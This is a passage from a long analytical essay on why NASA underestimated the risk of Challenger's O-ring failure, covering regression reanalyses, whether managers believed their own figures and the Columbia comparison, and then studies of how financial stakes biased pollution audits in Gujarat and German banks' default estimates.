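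A pattern of joint damage on cold flights was already visible by February 1985, when Thiokol first mentioned temperature in a flight review. Inspectors had by then examined the boosters from 14 flights. All three of the coldest had field-joint damage, compared with two of the other 11. If temperature made no difference, the three coldest flights would all be among the five damaged ones about 1 time in 36. This was a good reason to look further, though not conclusive, and NASA would have had about a year to do so before the accident.

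The teleconference participants considered only the seven flights with damage, which had launched at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. The two with blow-by in a field joint were the coldest and the warmest of the seven, which seemed to rule out an effect of temperature. The pattern becomes clear only when the 16 undamaged flights are included, because all of them launched at 66°F or above.

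### A regression on 23 flights

Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley published the best-known reanalysis, *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, in 1989. Statistics teachers now use it as a classroom example, for instance at the University of Waterloo. Hoadley had served on the National Research Council's committee, so the committee's calculations and the paper are not independent.

Dalal and his colleagues used logistic regression, a standard way to estimate how the probability of a yes-or-no event changes with another quantity. The event was damage to a primary O-ring in a field joint, whether from erosion, blow-by or heat. Each flight had six of these rings, so 23 flights had 138 in total, nine of them damaged.

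A probability has to stay between 0 and 1, which a straight line does not. The method therefore fits a line to the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of damage divided by the chance of no damage. Simonoff (1999) gives the fit for these flights:

log-odds of damage per O-ring = 5.085 − 0.1156 × temperature in °F

Each additional degree Fahrenheit multiplies the odds of damage by about 0.89. That factor is uncertain because so few rings were damaged, but its 95 percent interval, 0.81 to 0.98, excludes 1, which would mean no effect. Raising *e* to the log-odds gives the odds, and dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability. At 31°F, the Commission's figure for Challenger's joints, the log-odds are 1.50, the odds are about 4.5 to 1, and the probability is 0.82.

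| Temperature | Log-odds | Probability of damage per ring | Expected number damaged out of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75°F | −3.59 | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| 65°F | −2.43 | 0.08 | 0.5 |
| 53°F | −1.04 | 0.26 | 1.6 |
| 31°F | 1.50 | 0.82 | 4.9 |

The estimated probability at 31°F depends somewhat on what counts as damage. The University of Toronto's *Analysis of the Challenger O-Ring Failure Data* compares this fit with one based on another textbook's version of the data, which gives 0.99. The National Research Council counted only erosion and got 0.95, with a 90 percent interval from 0.5 to 1.

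### From damage to disaster

Several things had to go wrong in sequence for a field joint to fail, and seven flights had already returned with damaged field joints. The National Research Council's appendix illustrates the method by estimating the probability of each step for a joint at 31°F. The probability of 0.82 is not the chance of losing the shuttle.

1. Hot gas erodes the primary ring. The regression gives 0.95.
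2. Gas also blows past the eroded ring. This had happened to 7 of 24 eroded rings in field and nozzle joints, or 0.29.
3. The gas then damages the secondary ring. This had happened in 2 of those 7 cases, or 0.29.
4. The damaged secondary ring fails. No secondary ring had ever failed, so there was no direct evidence for this step.

The probabilities of the first three steps multiply to about 0.079 per joint. The appendix leaves the fourth unknown. If the secondary ring fails one time in four, the chance that at least one of the six joints fails is 1 − (1 − 0.079 × 0.25)⁶, or about 11 percent. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley put the probability of a catastrophic field-joint failure at 31°F at 13 percent or more, and estimated that waiting for 60°F would have reduced it to about 2 percent.

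The fourth step is a guess, but no reasonable guess would produce management's figure of 1 in 100,000. For this chain to give that figure, a secondary ring already damaged by hot gas would have to fail only about once in 48,000 times, and the only evidence that it would hold was that two rings had held.

Cold weather was only part of the problem. At 70°F, near the middle of the temperature range in the flight data, the same chain with the same guess of one in four gives a risk of roughly 1 in 300 per flight. A competent analyst could have told NASA that its figure for the boosters was hundreds of times too low even on a mild day.

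### Colder than any flight

The estimates for 31°F extrapolate 22 degrees below the coldest earlier flight. A logistic curve is convenient, but no physical law requires O-rings to follow one. The wide interval in the appendix reflects uncertainty about the curve's slope, but not the possibility that the curve has the wrong shape. No statistician could honestly have vouched for a figure of 13 percent on the evening of 27 January.

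But launching also required an extrapolation, because those who approved it had to assume that the joint would work about as well at 31°F as it had at 53°F, when gas got past two primary rings. The regression at least extended a trend in the data, and in Thiokol's bench tests the rings had recovered more slowly when cold. The uncertainty was a reason to wait for warmer weather, when the launch would have been within the range of past experience.

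Another objection is that the leak test could have caused the effect that the regression attributed to temperature, because all four cold flights came after NASA raised the test pressure for field joints in early 1984. Sorting the flights by both temperature and test pressure separates the two effects.

| Leak-test pressure | Damaged flights below 65°F | Damaged flights at 66°F or above |
|---|---|---|
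| Lower pressures | No such flights | 1 of 8 |
| 200 pounds per square inch | 4 of 4 | 2 of 11 |

Among the warmer flights, the higher pressure made little difference to damage. Six of the 15 flights at the higher pressure had damage, and those six included the four coldest, which would happen by chance about 1 time in 90. The National Research Council included both temperature and pressure in its regression and found no significant effect of pressure on the field joints. With so few flights, pressure may still have mattered somewhat, but it cannot easily explain the temperature pattern.

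Thiokol had fired full-size motors on the ground at 40, 45 and 49°F, and the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident recorded no O-ring damage in any of them. If the regression from the flights applied to these motors, which had three field joints each, the chance of finding all nine joints undamaged would have been about 1 in 440. Either the regression exaggerates the effect of cold, or the ground motors differed from flight motors in some way that protected their O-rings.

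The ground firings did differ from launches. Some had hand-packed putty, and the Commission's table marks their leak-test pressure as not applicable. Without that test, there would have been fewer holes in the putty. But Robison, Boisjoly, Hoeker and Young (2002) argue that a ground firing was harder on the joints than a launch, because the motor lay on its side, sagged out of round and bounced for the full two minutes. They also put the O-rings in the cold firings at 47 to 50°F, only slightly below the coldest earlier flight. The firings are therefore a good reason to doubt the exact slope of the curve, but they provide little evidence about how the joints would behave at 31°F.

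### Tufte and the engineers

Edward Tufte, a specialist in the graphic display of data, thought the engineers could have stopped the launch with a better chart. In *Visual Explanations* (1997) he examined the 13 charts that Thiokol used that evening. None of them plotted damage against temperature, and they omitted 92 percent of the flights' temperatures. The engineers also concentrated on blow-by, which encouraged the comparison between the flights at 53°F and 75°F. Tufte combined erosion, heat and blow-by into a single index of damage, on which the 53°F flight scored 11 and the 75°F flight scored 4. If the engineers had shown this index for every flight, he wrote, "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger in such cold weather."

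Robison and colleagues reply that the engineers did not have the data. They knew the O-ring temperatures for only two earlier flights. In September 1985, Boisjoly had asked for a long list of information that might help find the cause of the damage, including air temperatures at launch, but he received none of it. *Case study*, a textbook chapter on the accident, instead says that the engineers left out the undamaged flights because they thought those flights carried no information about temperature. Boisjoly's account deserves more weight because he was one of the engineers, although he was defending himself.

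Air temperature would not have been enough anyway, because the rings warm and cool slowly. At the January 1985 launch the air was at 64°F, but the rings were at about 53°F after several days of severe cold. Robison and colleagues accuse Tufte of mixing air and ring temperatures on one axis. The Commission's table labels all its figures as joint temperatures, which would mean the accusation is wrong. But the table lists one ground firing at 40°F, and Robison and colleagues identify 40°F as the air temperature of a test whose rings were at 48°F. If some of the flight figures are also air temperatures, every regression that uses them has an additional error of unknown size.

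Their other main criticism is that Tufte's index measures the wrong thing. The engineers worried less about total damage than about a ring failing to seal at all. The two flights with blow-by differed greatly in this respect. In January 1985 the grease behind the primary rings was jet black, over arcs of 80 and 110 degrees around the joints. In October, at 75°F, it was light gray, over 30 to 40 degrees. The warm flight had seemed to refute the engineers' case, but its milder blow-by supported it. The October blow-by also meant that the primary ring could fail to seal in ordinary weather.

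According to Robison and colleagues, the engineers would have preferred to stop flying until they had found the cause, but NASA had decided in August 1985 to continue. The engineers therefore recommended launching at no colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature of any earlier flight. Robison and colleagues do not claim that two flights prove a trend, and the engineers' reasoning was sound without a regression.

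The reply is a defense of the engineers' competence, but not of their organizations'. The Commission assembled the complete table of temperatures and damage within about four months of its appointment. NASA and Thiokol had been inspecting boosters for more than four years without giving anyone the job of recording the two together.

Tufte also overrates what his chart could have done. The engineers had already persuaded their own managers without it, and a scatterplot could not have given them the proof of failure they were then asked for. Anyone arguing for the launch could have added the ground firings to the chart as three points with no damage, all colder than any flight. Tufte thought those firings had little relevance, but Mulloy evidently disagreed, since he cited the 40°F firing that evening.

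### What the missing method explains

The flight record contained a warning about temperature that holds up after allowing for the leak test, and it made a risk of 1 in 100,000 indefensible at any temperature. NASA had no procedure that would have brought either fact to a manager's attention. The case for better analysis therefore doesn't depend on a perfect chart that night or on the exact figure of 13 percent. The lack of a procedure also helps with the problem that Lovingood poses for structural secrecy. He could know the hardware in detail and still be wrong by a factor of hundreds if he had never had to calculate anything from what he knew.

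The lack of a method doesn't explain why NASA's official figures were consistently low. People who guess without a method should err in both directions. The engineers at Marshall had no better method than Lovingood, yet their guesses were hundreds of times higher than his. NASA also had outside analysts' much higher estimates for the boosters, but set them aside.

The National Research Council considered judgment alone a poor basis for such decisions because it was exposed to "vagaries of attention, knowledge, opinion, and extraneous pressures." A calculation can be biased too, but a critic can find the assumption that produced the answer and challenge it, as the Air Force did with the plutonium study. Nobody could do that with Lovingood's figure. Without a method, NASA had little protection against schedule pressure or the habit of accepting damage, either of which could lower an estimate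 without leaving an error for anyone to find.

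## Whether managers believed their own figures

Lovingood had no calculation behind his 1 in 100,000, but he could still have believed it. Feynman ended his appendix with two possible reasons for management's figure and did not choose between them. NASA may have wanted to assure the government of its success to keep its funding, or managers may have sincerely believed the figure, which would show "an almost incredible lack of communication" with their own engineers. Elsewhere he accused management of exaggerating the shuttle's reliability "to the point of fantasy", but he also wrote that officials "fooled themselves" into thinking they understood the erosion.

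The explanations of the gap differ on whether managers believed their own figures. Schedule pressure could have led managers to misstate a risk they knew about or to convince themselves that it was small. The explanations based on the gradual acceptance of damage and the lack of a method both assume that managers believed what they said. Feynman didn't say how to tell misstatement from sincere error, but we would expect different evidence from each.

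| Evidence | If managers overstated reliability to secure funds | If managers believed their figure |
|---|---|---|
| Private documents | Gloomier than what NASA told outsiders | About as confident as what NASA told outsiders |
| Warnings | Managers received them and kept them from the people who paid | Warnings faded, or managers heard them and were not persuaded |
| New managers | The same claims, for as long as funding depends on them | The same claims, for as long as habits and reporting stay the same |

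Replacing the managers is therefore a good way to find out whether particular people were to blame, but it reveals little about whether managers believed their own figures unless the funding or the reporting changes too.

### What the number meant to the people who used it

Some of those who quoted 1 in 100,000 may have had no belief about how often a disaster would happen. Allinson (1998), in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, reports that NASA's risk assessors started with words and then translated them into numbers. "Frequent" became 1 in 100, "reasonably probable" 1 in 1,000, "occasional" 1 in 10,000 and "remote" 1 in 100,000. Anyone who sincerely thought a disaster was remote would arrive at management's figure without counting anything. The engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was a thousand times higher, but only three steps away on this scale. It would have meant "frequent", which poorly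 describes something that had not happened in 24 flights.

Lovingood's behavior fits this reading. He gave Feynman a number only after the accident, when pressed, and then sent him the document it came from. A manager trying to advertise the shuttle would probably have volunteered the number.

The plutonium study is the best evidence for deliberate misstatement, since NASA set aside solid rockets' record of 1 failure in 40 in a document meant to win approval for a launch. This is close to Feynman's first hypothesis, except that the goal would be launch approval rather than money. But people can choose a convenient assumption and believe it, and NASA's chief engineer, Silveira, was still defending the low figure after Challenger was lost.

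### What managers said and wrote about the joint

Managers rarely wrote down probabilities, so the evidence about their beliefs mostly concerns the joint. Lovingood told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that the secondary ring would work as a backup unless the parts fit badly and the primary ring failed more than about 170 milliseconds after ignition. Hardy and Mulloy also thought the joint had a backup except when the fit was at its worst. All three gave these accounts after the accident, when they had a strong motive to say the joint had a backup.

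Documents from before the accident support the view that managers believed their own figures. In early 1984 Thiokol told Marshall that new measurements showed the secondary ring would stay in place, though Marshall's own engineers disputed the numbers. In February 1985, more than two years after the joint had lost its 1R (redundant) label, the latest damage was listed as acceptable on the chart for the top-level readiness review because of "limited exposure time and redundancy". That chart was prepared for superiors and may have been meant only to reassure them. Boisjoly's memo of July 1985 is stronger evidence because he wrote it to attack the prevailing view, which he described as "to fly without fear of failure".

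The Rogers Commission concluded in *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, a chapter of its report, that neither Thiokol's management nor Marshall's project managers appeared to believe the O-ring risk was critical. This finding is notable because the Commission blamed both groups.

Managers' belief in the backup became much harder to justify from the summer of 1985, when Thiokol and Marshall told headquarters that the secondary ring might not seal if the field joint's primary ring leaked. A manager who still relied on the secondary ring in January 1986 was ignoring his own organization's briefing. In September 1985, Marshall's director of science and engineering, Kingsbury, had also written to Mulloy that the problem needed priority attention and did not seem to be getting it.

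The arguments on the night before the launch suggest how managers could have believed their own figures. According to McDonald's 2009 memoir *Truth, Lies, and O-Rings*, quoted in Understanding Society's *O-rings and production pressure* (2019), Hardy complained that Thiokol had considered only the primary ring. He said the secondary was in a better position to seal because the leak check pushes it toward its sealing position. On the same call, Mulloy defended the launch on the basis that the joint officially had one seal. These arguments conflict, and if the two men had been hiding a danger they both recognized, they would have done better to agree on a story. It looks more as though each was confident that the joint would hold and used whatever argument he could find. Pressure to launch may well have encouraged this failure of judgment, but the managers could still have been sincere.

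### What went up the chain and what did not

Several senior officials said they had never heard how serious the joint's problems were. John Young, who headed the astronaut office, called it "the secret seal, which no one that we know knew about." Silveira said that if he had known in 1982 that the seal had no reliable backup, "I would have insisted that we get busy right now on a design change." James Beggs, a former head of NASA, recalled no specific concern about the joint, the rings or the putty.

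These statements fit Feynman's second hypothesis, but they came after the accident. When Silveira publicly defended the figure of 1 in 100,000, the O-ring problem was already widely known, so ignorance of the joint cannot have been his only reason for believing the number.

According to the Commission's summary of the readiness reviews, Marshall reported at the top-level review in July 1985 that a primary ring in a nozzle joint had failed to seal, but not that the erosion was more than twice the maximum the engineers had most recently predicted. Nobody mentioned the damage from the October 1985 flight at the top-level review for the next flight. The omitted facts were the ones that would have made a skeptic doubt the analysis.

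But Mulloy did not always act like a man suppressing bad news. A week after the cold flight of January 1985, he sent an urgent message ordering that the next readiness review cover every case of O-ring erosion or of gas getting past a primary ring. He then took Thiokol's long analysis, including its warning about cold, to the next level at Marshall. That August, headquarters received a detailed history of the damage. The record fits a manager who considered the problem solved for the purposes of each flight and reported it that way.

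It also shows that neither of Feynman's hypotheses fits "management" as a whole. Headquarters officials dealt with Congress and had the strongest motive to overstate the shuttle's reliability, but they knew relatively little about the joint. Marshall's managers knew a great deal about it. They had heard the engineers and were not persuaded, so a lack of communication can't explain their confidence.

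### Following the rules

Vaughan rejects what she calls the "amoral calculator" view, in which managers knowingly gambled, largely because she found that they followed NASA's rules. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, Vaughan (1998) grants that production pressure played a critical part in the decision. In a passage from her book that Understanding Society quotes, she writes that even NASA's most outspoken critics, including McDonald, Boisjoly and Feynman, did not accuse anyone of knowingly risking lives that night to meet a schedule.

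Managers' compliance with the rules is weak evidence that they believed their own figures. Meiksins (1997), in *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision*, accepts most of Vaughan's case but objects that inferring innocence from compliance "tends to assume what needs to be proven". People can follow every rule while privately doubting that the shuttle is safe. It is also doubtful that managers did follow the rules, since Marshall did not report the launch constraint to Level II as NASA required.

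Allinson objects to the word "mistake", which he thinks makes a deadly choice sound like a harmless slip. He argues that a manager who knew of the engineers' objections should have told top officials, even if that meant breaking the reporting rules, and that the astronauts had a right to know too. He also points out that Vaughan describes senior officials deliberately weakening the safety system, which he thinks she cannot reconcile with an innocent mistake. This is a strong argument about responsibility, but it settles little about what managers believed, because someone can sincerely believe a launch is safe and still be to blame for how he came to believe it.

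Vaughan also thinks a knowing gamble would have made little sense, given what a disaster would do to NASA. But an ambitious manager might have taken the gamble, depending on the odds he had in mind. At a risk of 1 in 100 per flight and 15 flights a year, a manager who expected to hold his job for two years had about a 74 percent chance of not losing a shuttle in that time.

NASA's choice of passengers is ambiguous for the same reason. In April 1985 it flew Jake Garn, who chaired the Senate subcommittee that handled its budget. NASA would have had no qualms about this if it believed its own figure. But even if it privately put the risk at 1 in 100, it had a 99 percent chance of bringing him home safely and gaining his goodwill. Feynman thought the worst consequence of the low figure was that it encouraged ordinary citizens to fly as if the shuttle were an airliner, which it did whether or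 not managers believed it.

### The objections of people who were there

McDonald refused to sign Thiokol's recommendation to launch, and his memoir describes how much the company stood to lose. NASA was considering a second supplier for the boosters and had not yet signed the contract for the next batch of motors. Together, these could have cost Thiokol more than a billion dollars, according to Understanding Society, a site written by the philosopher Daniel Little. Little concludes that executives at NASA and Thiokol put business ahead of safety, and he finds no sign of significant disagreement among the engineers.

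The case for sincere belief is weakest at Thiokol. Managers there reversed their engineers' recommendation in about half an hour without any new data, which looks more like deference to a customer than a change of mind. Meiksins notes that Vaughan seems to have had limited access to events inside the company, so worry about the rings may have been greater there than her account suggests. Ebeling, for example, had come to think that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it fixed the joint. He told the Commission that he had said so, but not to the right people.

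Still, the engineers were less united before that night than Little suggests. On 10 December 1985 McDonald himself wrote to Marshall asking it to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, while noting that a full solution was some time away. Marshall had asked for the closure, and McDonald may not have thought the joint safe. But his letter shows that he could treat the problem as paperwork seven weeks before he risked his career over it, so we should be slow to infer from similar paperwork that a manager was lying.

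Boisjoly's complaints show that Thiokol's managers were warned, but they also suggest that the managers did not believe him. In July 1985 he warned his superiors that without a timely fix Thiokol might lose the contract to a competitor or NASA might lose a flight. In October he wrote that management was not supporting the O-ring team and that even NASA had noticed. If the managers had privately shared his fear, they would have had a commercial reason to hurry, yet they moved slowly.

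Slashdot's *Remembering Allan McDonald the Engineer Who Said 'No' To the Challenger Launch* excerpts an obituary in which Mark Maier, who made a documentary about the launch decision, credits McDonald with exposing a NASA cover-up after the accident. A cover-up after seven deaths is evidence that officials knew how their decision would look, but it is much weaker evidence of what they had expected before the launch.

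### Culture and power

The sociologist Charles Perrow, known for his theory of "normal accidents", raised a different objection. He considers such accidents unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and that leave little time to intervene. Vaughan's book classes Challenger as a normal accident, but Allinson notes that Perrow did not. Perrow charged that Vaughan had substituted culture for power. In his view, people with authority pushed a launch through over the objections of people without it, and explaining the decision by a shared culture obscures this by treating everyone as a participant.

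The charge fits the Thiokol caucus well. Four managers made the decision and the engineers had no vote, so "shared belief" poorly describes how it was reached. The charge is less apt for the earlier flights, since Boisjoly himself had been comfortable with launching in normal weather.

Vaughan's defenders can reply that her account includes power. Her book describes how powerful people far from the engineering work made decisions that compromised the shuttle's design and the conditions in which others judged its risks. The chapter she largely wrote for the Columbia board says more explicitly that "structure and hierarchy represent power and status" and that the obstacles engineers faced were political as well as psychological.

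Mason could also have used his power to overrule Boisjoly and still been completely confident that the launch was safe. That power explains why his judgment prevailed. It may also help explain how a wrong belief survived, because a manager who can end an argument has less need to answer the objections.

### Columbia as a test

By 2003 the shuttle had flown 87 more missions, and the program's managers were largely different people. Columbia launched on 16 January. Almost 82 seconds into the flight, a large piece of insulating foam broke off a ramp on the external tank, near the struts that held the orbiter's nose, and struck the left wing. The shuttle broke up on its way home on 1 February, killing all seven aboard.

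NASA's specifications did not allow the tank to shed foam onto the orbiter, but it had done so since the first flight. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that foam had come off the left ramp on about 10 percent of the flights for which pictures existed. In October 2002 a large piece from the same area hit one of the boosters. Managers had formally classed earlier losses from the ramp as anomalies, but they gave this one a lower status. They set the deadline for corrective action after the next flight, then moved it to after Columbia's flight.

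Once Columbia was in orbit, engineers wanted pictures of the wing from Defense Department cameras. Managers canceled the first request because it had not gone through proper channels. They asked the engineers to show a "mandatory need" for images, which was difficult to do without seeing the damage. Boeing's analysts estimated the damage with a computer model called Crater, although the strike was 400 times outside the limits for which the model had been validated. They reported that their result was uncertain, but another manager left out that warning when summarizing the analysis aloud for the team running the mission. Linda Ham, who chaired that team, repeatedly described foam as a maintenance problem. She was also due to manage the launch of the next flight, which a long inquiry into foam could have delayed.

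The board saw the same pattern as in 1986. Each time, NASA accepted damage that its design prohibited, treated safe returns as evidence of safety, and made worried engineers prove that the shuttle was in danger. The board concluded that NASA could not solve its problems "simply by retirements, resignations, or transferring personnel", though it also held individuals responsible for their actions.

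Vaughan was the comparison's main author, so it does not independently confirm her theory. It also makes the two histories look more alike than they were. NASA changed the booster joint's label from Criticality 1R to Criticality 1, but the comparison describes NASA raising the joint to 1 and then demoting it to 1R, much as NASA later downgraded the foam.

In her chapter of a spaceflight history published by NASA (2006), Vaughan points out two differences between Columbia's foam strikes and Challenger's O-ring problem. Engineers had expected damage to the orbiter's heat-resistant tiles before the shuttle flew, so they saw foam strikes as a repair cost. Investigators also found no series of worried memos about foam like the one about O-rings, so managers apparently had little alarm to suppress before Columbia's last flight. NASA could evidently accept a fatal hazard for years without anyone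 lying about it. That makes sincere error a more plausible account of Challenger, but it doesn't rule out that someone in 1986 knew better.

The decisions made after Columbia's launch are stronger evidence that managers believed their own figures. Before a launch, a manager who fears a 1 in 100 risk can hope that the flight will succeed anyway. Once foam has hit the wing, refusing to look at the damage would not save the shuttle or the agency's budget. Ham's conduct makes the most sense if she thought that the foam was harmless or that nobody could help the crew anyway. A few days after the accident, the program's manager, Ron Dittemore, held up a similar piece of foam at a press conference and said of the problem, "We were comfortable with it."

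The second accident is strong evidence against blaming a few bad managers. It does not separate sincere belief from the influence of money, because NASA's circumstances had hardly changed. The agency was still short of funds and dependent on Congress, and it was trying to launch a part of the International Space Station by February 2004. The pressure could have led people to give figures they did not believe, or to believe figures because they were convenient.

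Columbia also shows that an honest risk estimate isn't enough. Managers in 2003 had access to estimates hundreds of times higher than the old 1 in 100,000, but they still treated the specific hazard they faced as a maintenance issue.

### The record that could settle it

The Commission's files are in the National Archives. Vaughan describes more than 200,000 NASA and contractor documents and over 9,000 pages of interview transcripts. Neither she nor the Commission reported a private document in which a manager put the risk near the engineers' figure. This is only weak evidence that managers believed their own figures, because NASA rarely asked them for a probability.

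The best evidence of whether managers believed their figures would be the drafts and letters behind the plutonium study of February 1985. They might show who chose 1 in 100,000 for the boosters, whether that person had the 1-in-40 count available, and whether anyone gave colleagues a different number. For Thiokol, the best evidence would be notes that its four managers made before the accident. The company held its caucus off the teleconference line, and accounts of the discussion come from people recalling it after they knew the shuttle had been destroyed.

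## Whether a financial stake shifts risk estimates in other industries

Challenger is a single case, and no other agency flew the shuttle without depending on Congress for money. The record can show that NASA's low estimates suited its interests, but not what NASA would have estimated without those interests. To test whether a stake shifts estimates, researchers need many estimates of the same kind of risk, some from people with a stake in the answer and some from people without one, and a measurement of the actual risk. Economists have come close to this with pollution readings in India and loan defaults in Germany.

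### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomized trial run with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which visited three times a year to measure pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases. Each plant chose and paid its auditor. An auditor caught filing false reports could lose its certificate, but the regulator checked very little. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

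The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half stayed under the old system. For the rest, the researchers and the regulator made four changes:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, so it could not shop for a lenient one.
2. They paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the auditor.
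4. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the engineers also took readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7 percent of these plants exceeded the legal limit for soot and dust from boiler chimneys, but the engineers found that 59 percent did. The auditors had placed 73 percent of plants between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, while the engineers found only 19 percent in that range. The engineers also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, which suggests that auditors were inventing plausible numbers rather than lowering real ones. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

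Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent, and the average gap between reported and true pollution fell by nearly 70 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from better firms joining the trial. But when the researchers compared these firms' errors against the engineers' readings, the improvement was smaller and could have been due to chance. The plants then cut their pollution, mostly among the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. Some false reporting continued, with auditors placing 39 percent of plants just below the limit for soot and dust, where the engineers found 14 percent.

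The trial tested all the changes together, so it cannot isolate the effect of who paid the auditors. The old price did not cover the cost of an honest audit and the new fee did, so some of the improvement may have come from auditors being able to afford the work. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay would have achieved much without the repeat visits. Reported pollution also jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, though the researchers did not randomize its timing.

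Gujarat's audit market was also unusually bad before the trial. Regulators, auditors and plants had told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. The trial therefore shows how much a stake can distort reports, but the usual distortion may be smaller. Auditors who report readings they never took also know they are making them up, so the trial is better evidence of what people with a stake will report than of what they come to believe.

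### Banks that estimated their own risk

Bank regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses if borrowers fail to repay. Capital is expensive, so banks generally prefer to hold less of it. In 2007 the international agreement Basel II let banks use their own models to set the requirement. A bank estimated the probability that a borrower would default within a year, and a lower estimate reduced the capital it had to hold.

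*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studied the 45 German banks that adopted this approach. The banks moved their loans to the new rules in stages, as supervisors approved each model. During the transition, the banks reported default estimates for all their loans, but the estimates affected required capital only for the loans already moved.

This allowed a comparison that isolates the incentive unusually well. Suppose two banks lend to the same firm, and only one has moved its loan to the new rules. Both estimate the chance that the firm will default within a year, but only the bank using the new rules can hold less capital by making its estimate low. A difference between their estimates cannot come from the firm or the state of the economy. One bank might be more optimistic in general, so the researchers also compared loans within each bank.

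Banks' default estimates for the same firm in the same year were 22 to 29 percent lower when the estimates affected capital than when they did not. From 2008 to 2012, the estimates that affected capital were below the actual default rate every year, while the others were about right in 2008 and slightly too high afterward. On average, the banks predicted defaults on 1.8 percent of the loans under the new rules and 2.6 percent of the rest, but the loans under the new rules defaulted more often.

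Under the capital formula, banks had the most to gain from lowering the risk estimates for their safest borrowers, and those estimates were the least accurate. The table divides the loans under the new rules into four equal groups by predicted risk.

| Predicted chance of default within a year | Actual defaults, as a multiple of the prediction | Capital required per €100 of unsecured lending | Capital required if the bank had used actual defaults |
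|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Honest mistakes could produce some of this pattern, but probably not all of it. Sorting loans by predicted risk puts underestimates in the lowest group. It should also put overestimates in the highest group, yet defaults there still exceeded the predictions. Other comparisons also suggest that incentives played a part. Banks with less spare capital gave lower risk estimates for the same firm in the same year, as did banks that depended more on lending for their income. Behn and colleagues calculated that correct estimates would have required the banks to hold another €34.7 billion of capital against their unsecured loans, an increase of about 76 percent.

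Unlike NASA, the banks had formal methods for estimating risk. Many had more than 100 risk models, and supervisors had examined the ones that determined capital. Those models ranked borrowers by default risk well, and better than the other models did, but they underestimated the overall level of risk. A formal method may be necessary for a good estimate, but it doesn't remove the influence of a financial stake.

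It is less certain that the banks knew their estimates were low. They charged higher interest on loans under the new rules, even to the same firm, which Behn and colleagues take as a sign that the banks understood the risk. The researchers inferred these rates from repayment records, which they could do for only a small part of the sample. The low estimates could instead be honest mistakes, because the bank that is most optimistic about a new customer tends to win the loan. Behn and colleagues accept that this may also have happened, but an optimistic bank should charge less interest.

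The bias was concentrated in loans made after the reform. Banks did not lower their estimates for existing borrowers when those loans moved to the new rules. Supervisors might have noticed such a reduction. The models accepted some subjective information, such as the quality of a firm's management, so a loan officer could lower an estimate by leaving out a doubt, without writing anything false.

Behn and colleagues cite three papers, by Plosser and Santos, Begley and coauthors, and Berg and Koziol, that confirm their findings in different settings. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia, who compared a credit rating agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the agency paid by companies had more business at stake. The effect varied among the German banks, with larger ones understating default risk less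 than smaller ones.

### How bias arises without lying

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that most professionals with a conflict of interest do not notice its effect on them. Their main example is the accountants who check the books of American companies. The law requires these auditors to be independent, but the company they audit hires and pays them. Moore and colleagues think that deliberate corruption is the exception, and that more often pressure to slant conclusions builds gradually while the auditor continues to feel that each judgment is justified. They call this process "moral seduction".

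The theory draws on research into motivated reasoning, the tendency to reach the conclusion one wants to be true. People can do this by holding unwelcome evidence to a higher standard than welcome evidence, while believing they are being careful. Lund's account of how Marshall's managers received the argument for waiting on the night before Challenger's launch fits this description.

In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, three of the same researchers, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), tested whether people believe their own biased judgments by comparing participants' public statements with their private judgments. Private judgments shifted along with public ones, even when participants had a clear incentive to be objective. If people with a stake had only been saying what suited their side, their private judgments should have stayed neutral. The researchers concluded that the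 participants believed their biased assessments.

Evidence that NASA's managers believed their failure estimate of 1 in 100,000 would show that they weren't lying, but it wouldn't rule out that NASA's need for launches and money influenced the estimate. Moore and colleagues recommend skepticism when auditors say they are independent, and the same reasoning applies to managers who said after the accident that the schedule had not affected them.

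Nelson, a critic of the theory, argued for trusting the auditing profession and collecting more data before reforming it. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006), in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, replied that doing nothing was riskier than reform. Nelson's call for more data was reasonable, because a run of accounting scandals cannot show how often auditors with the same conflict do honest work. The Gujarat trial later provided some of that data. Auditors in the trial became more accurate when the rules changed, which is grounds for optimism. But the same reforms may not work on unconscious bias, because someone who is unaware of a bias, unlike someone who invents readings, has nothing obvious to stop doing. In the 2010 experiments, an incentive to be objective did not remove the bias.

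### Boeing and the label on a failure

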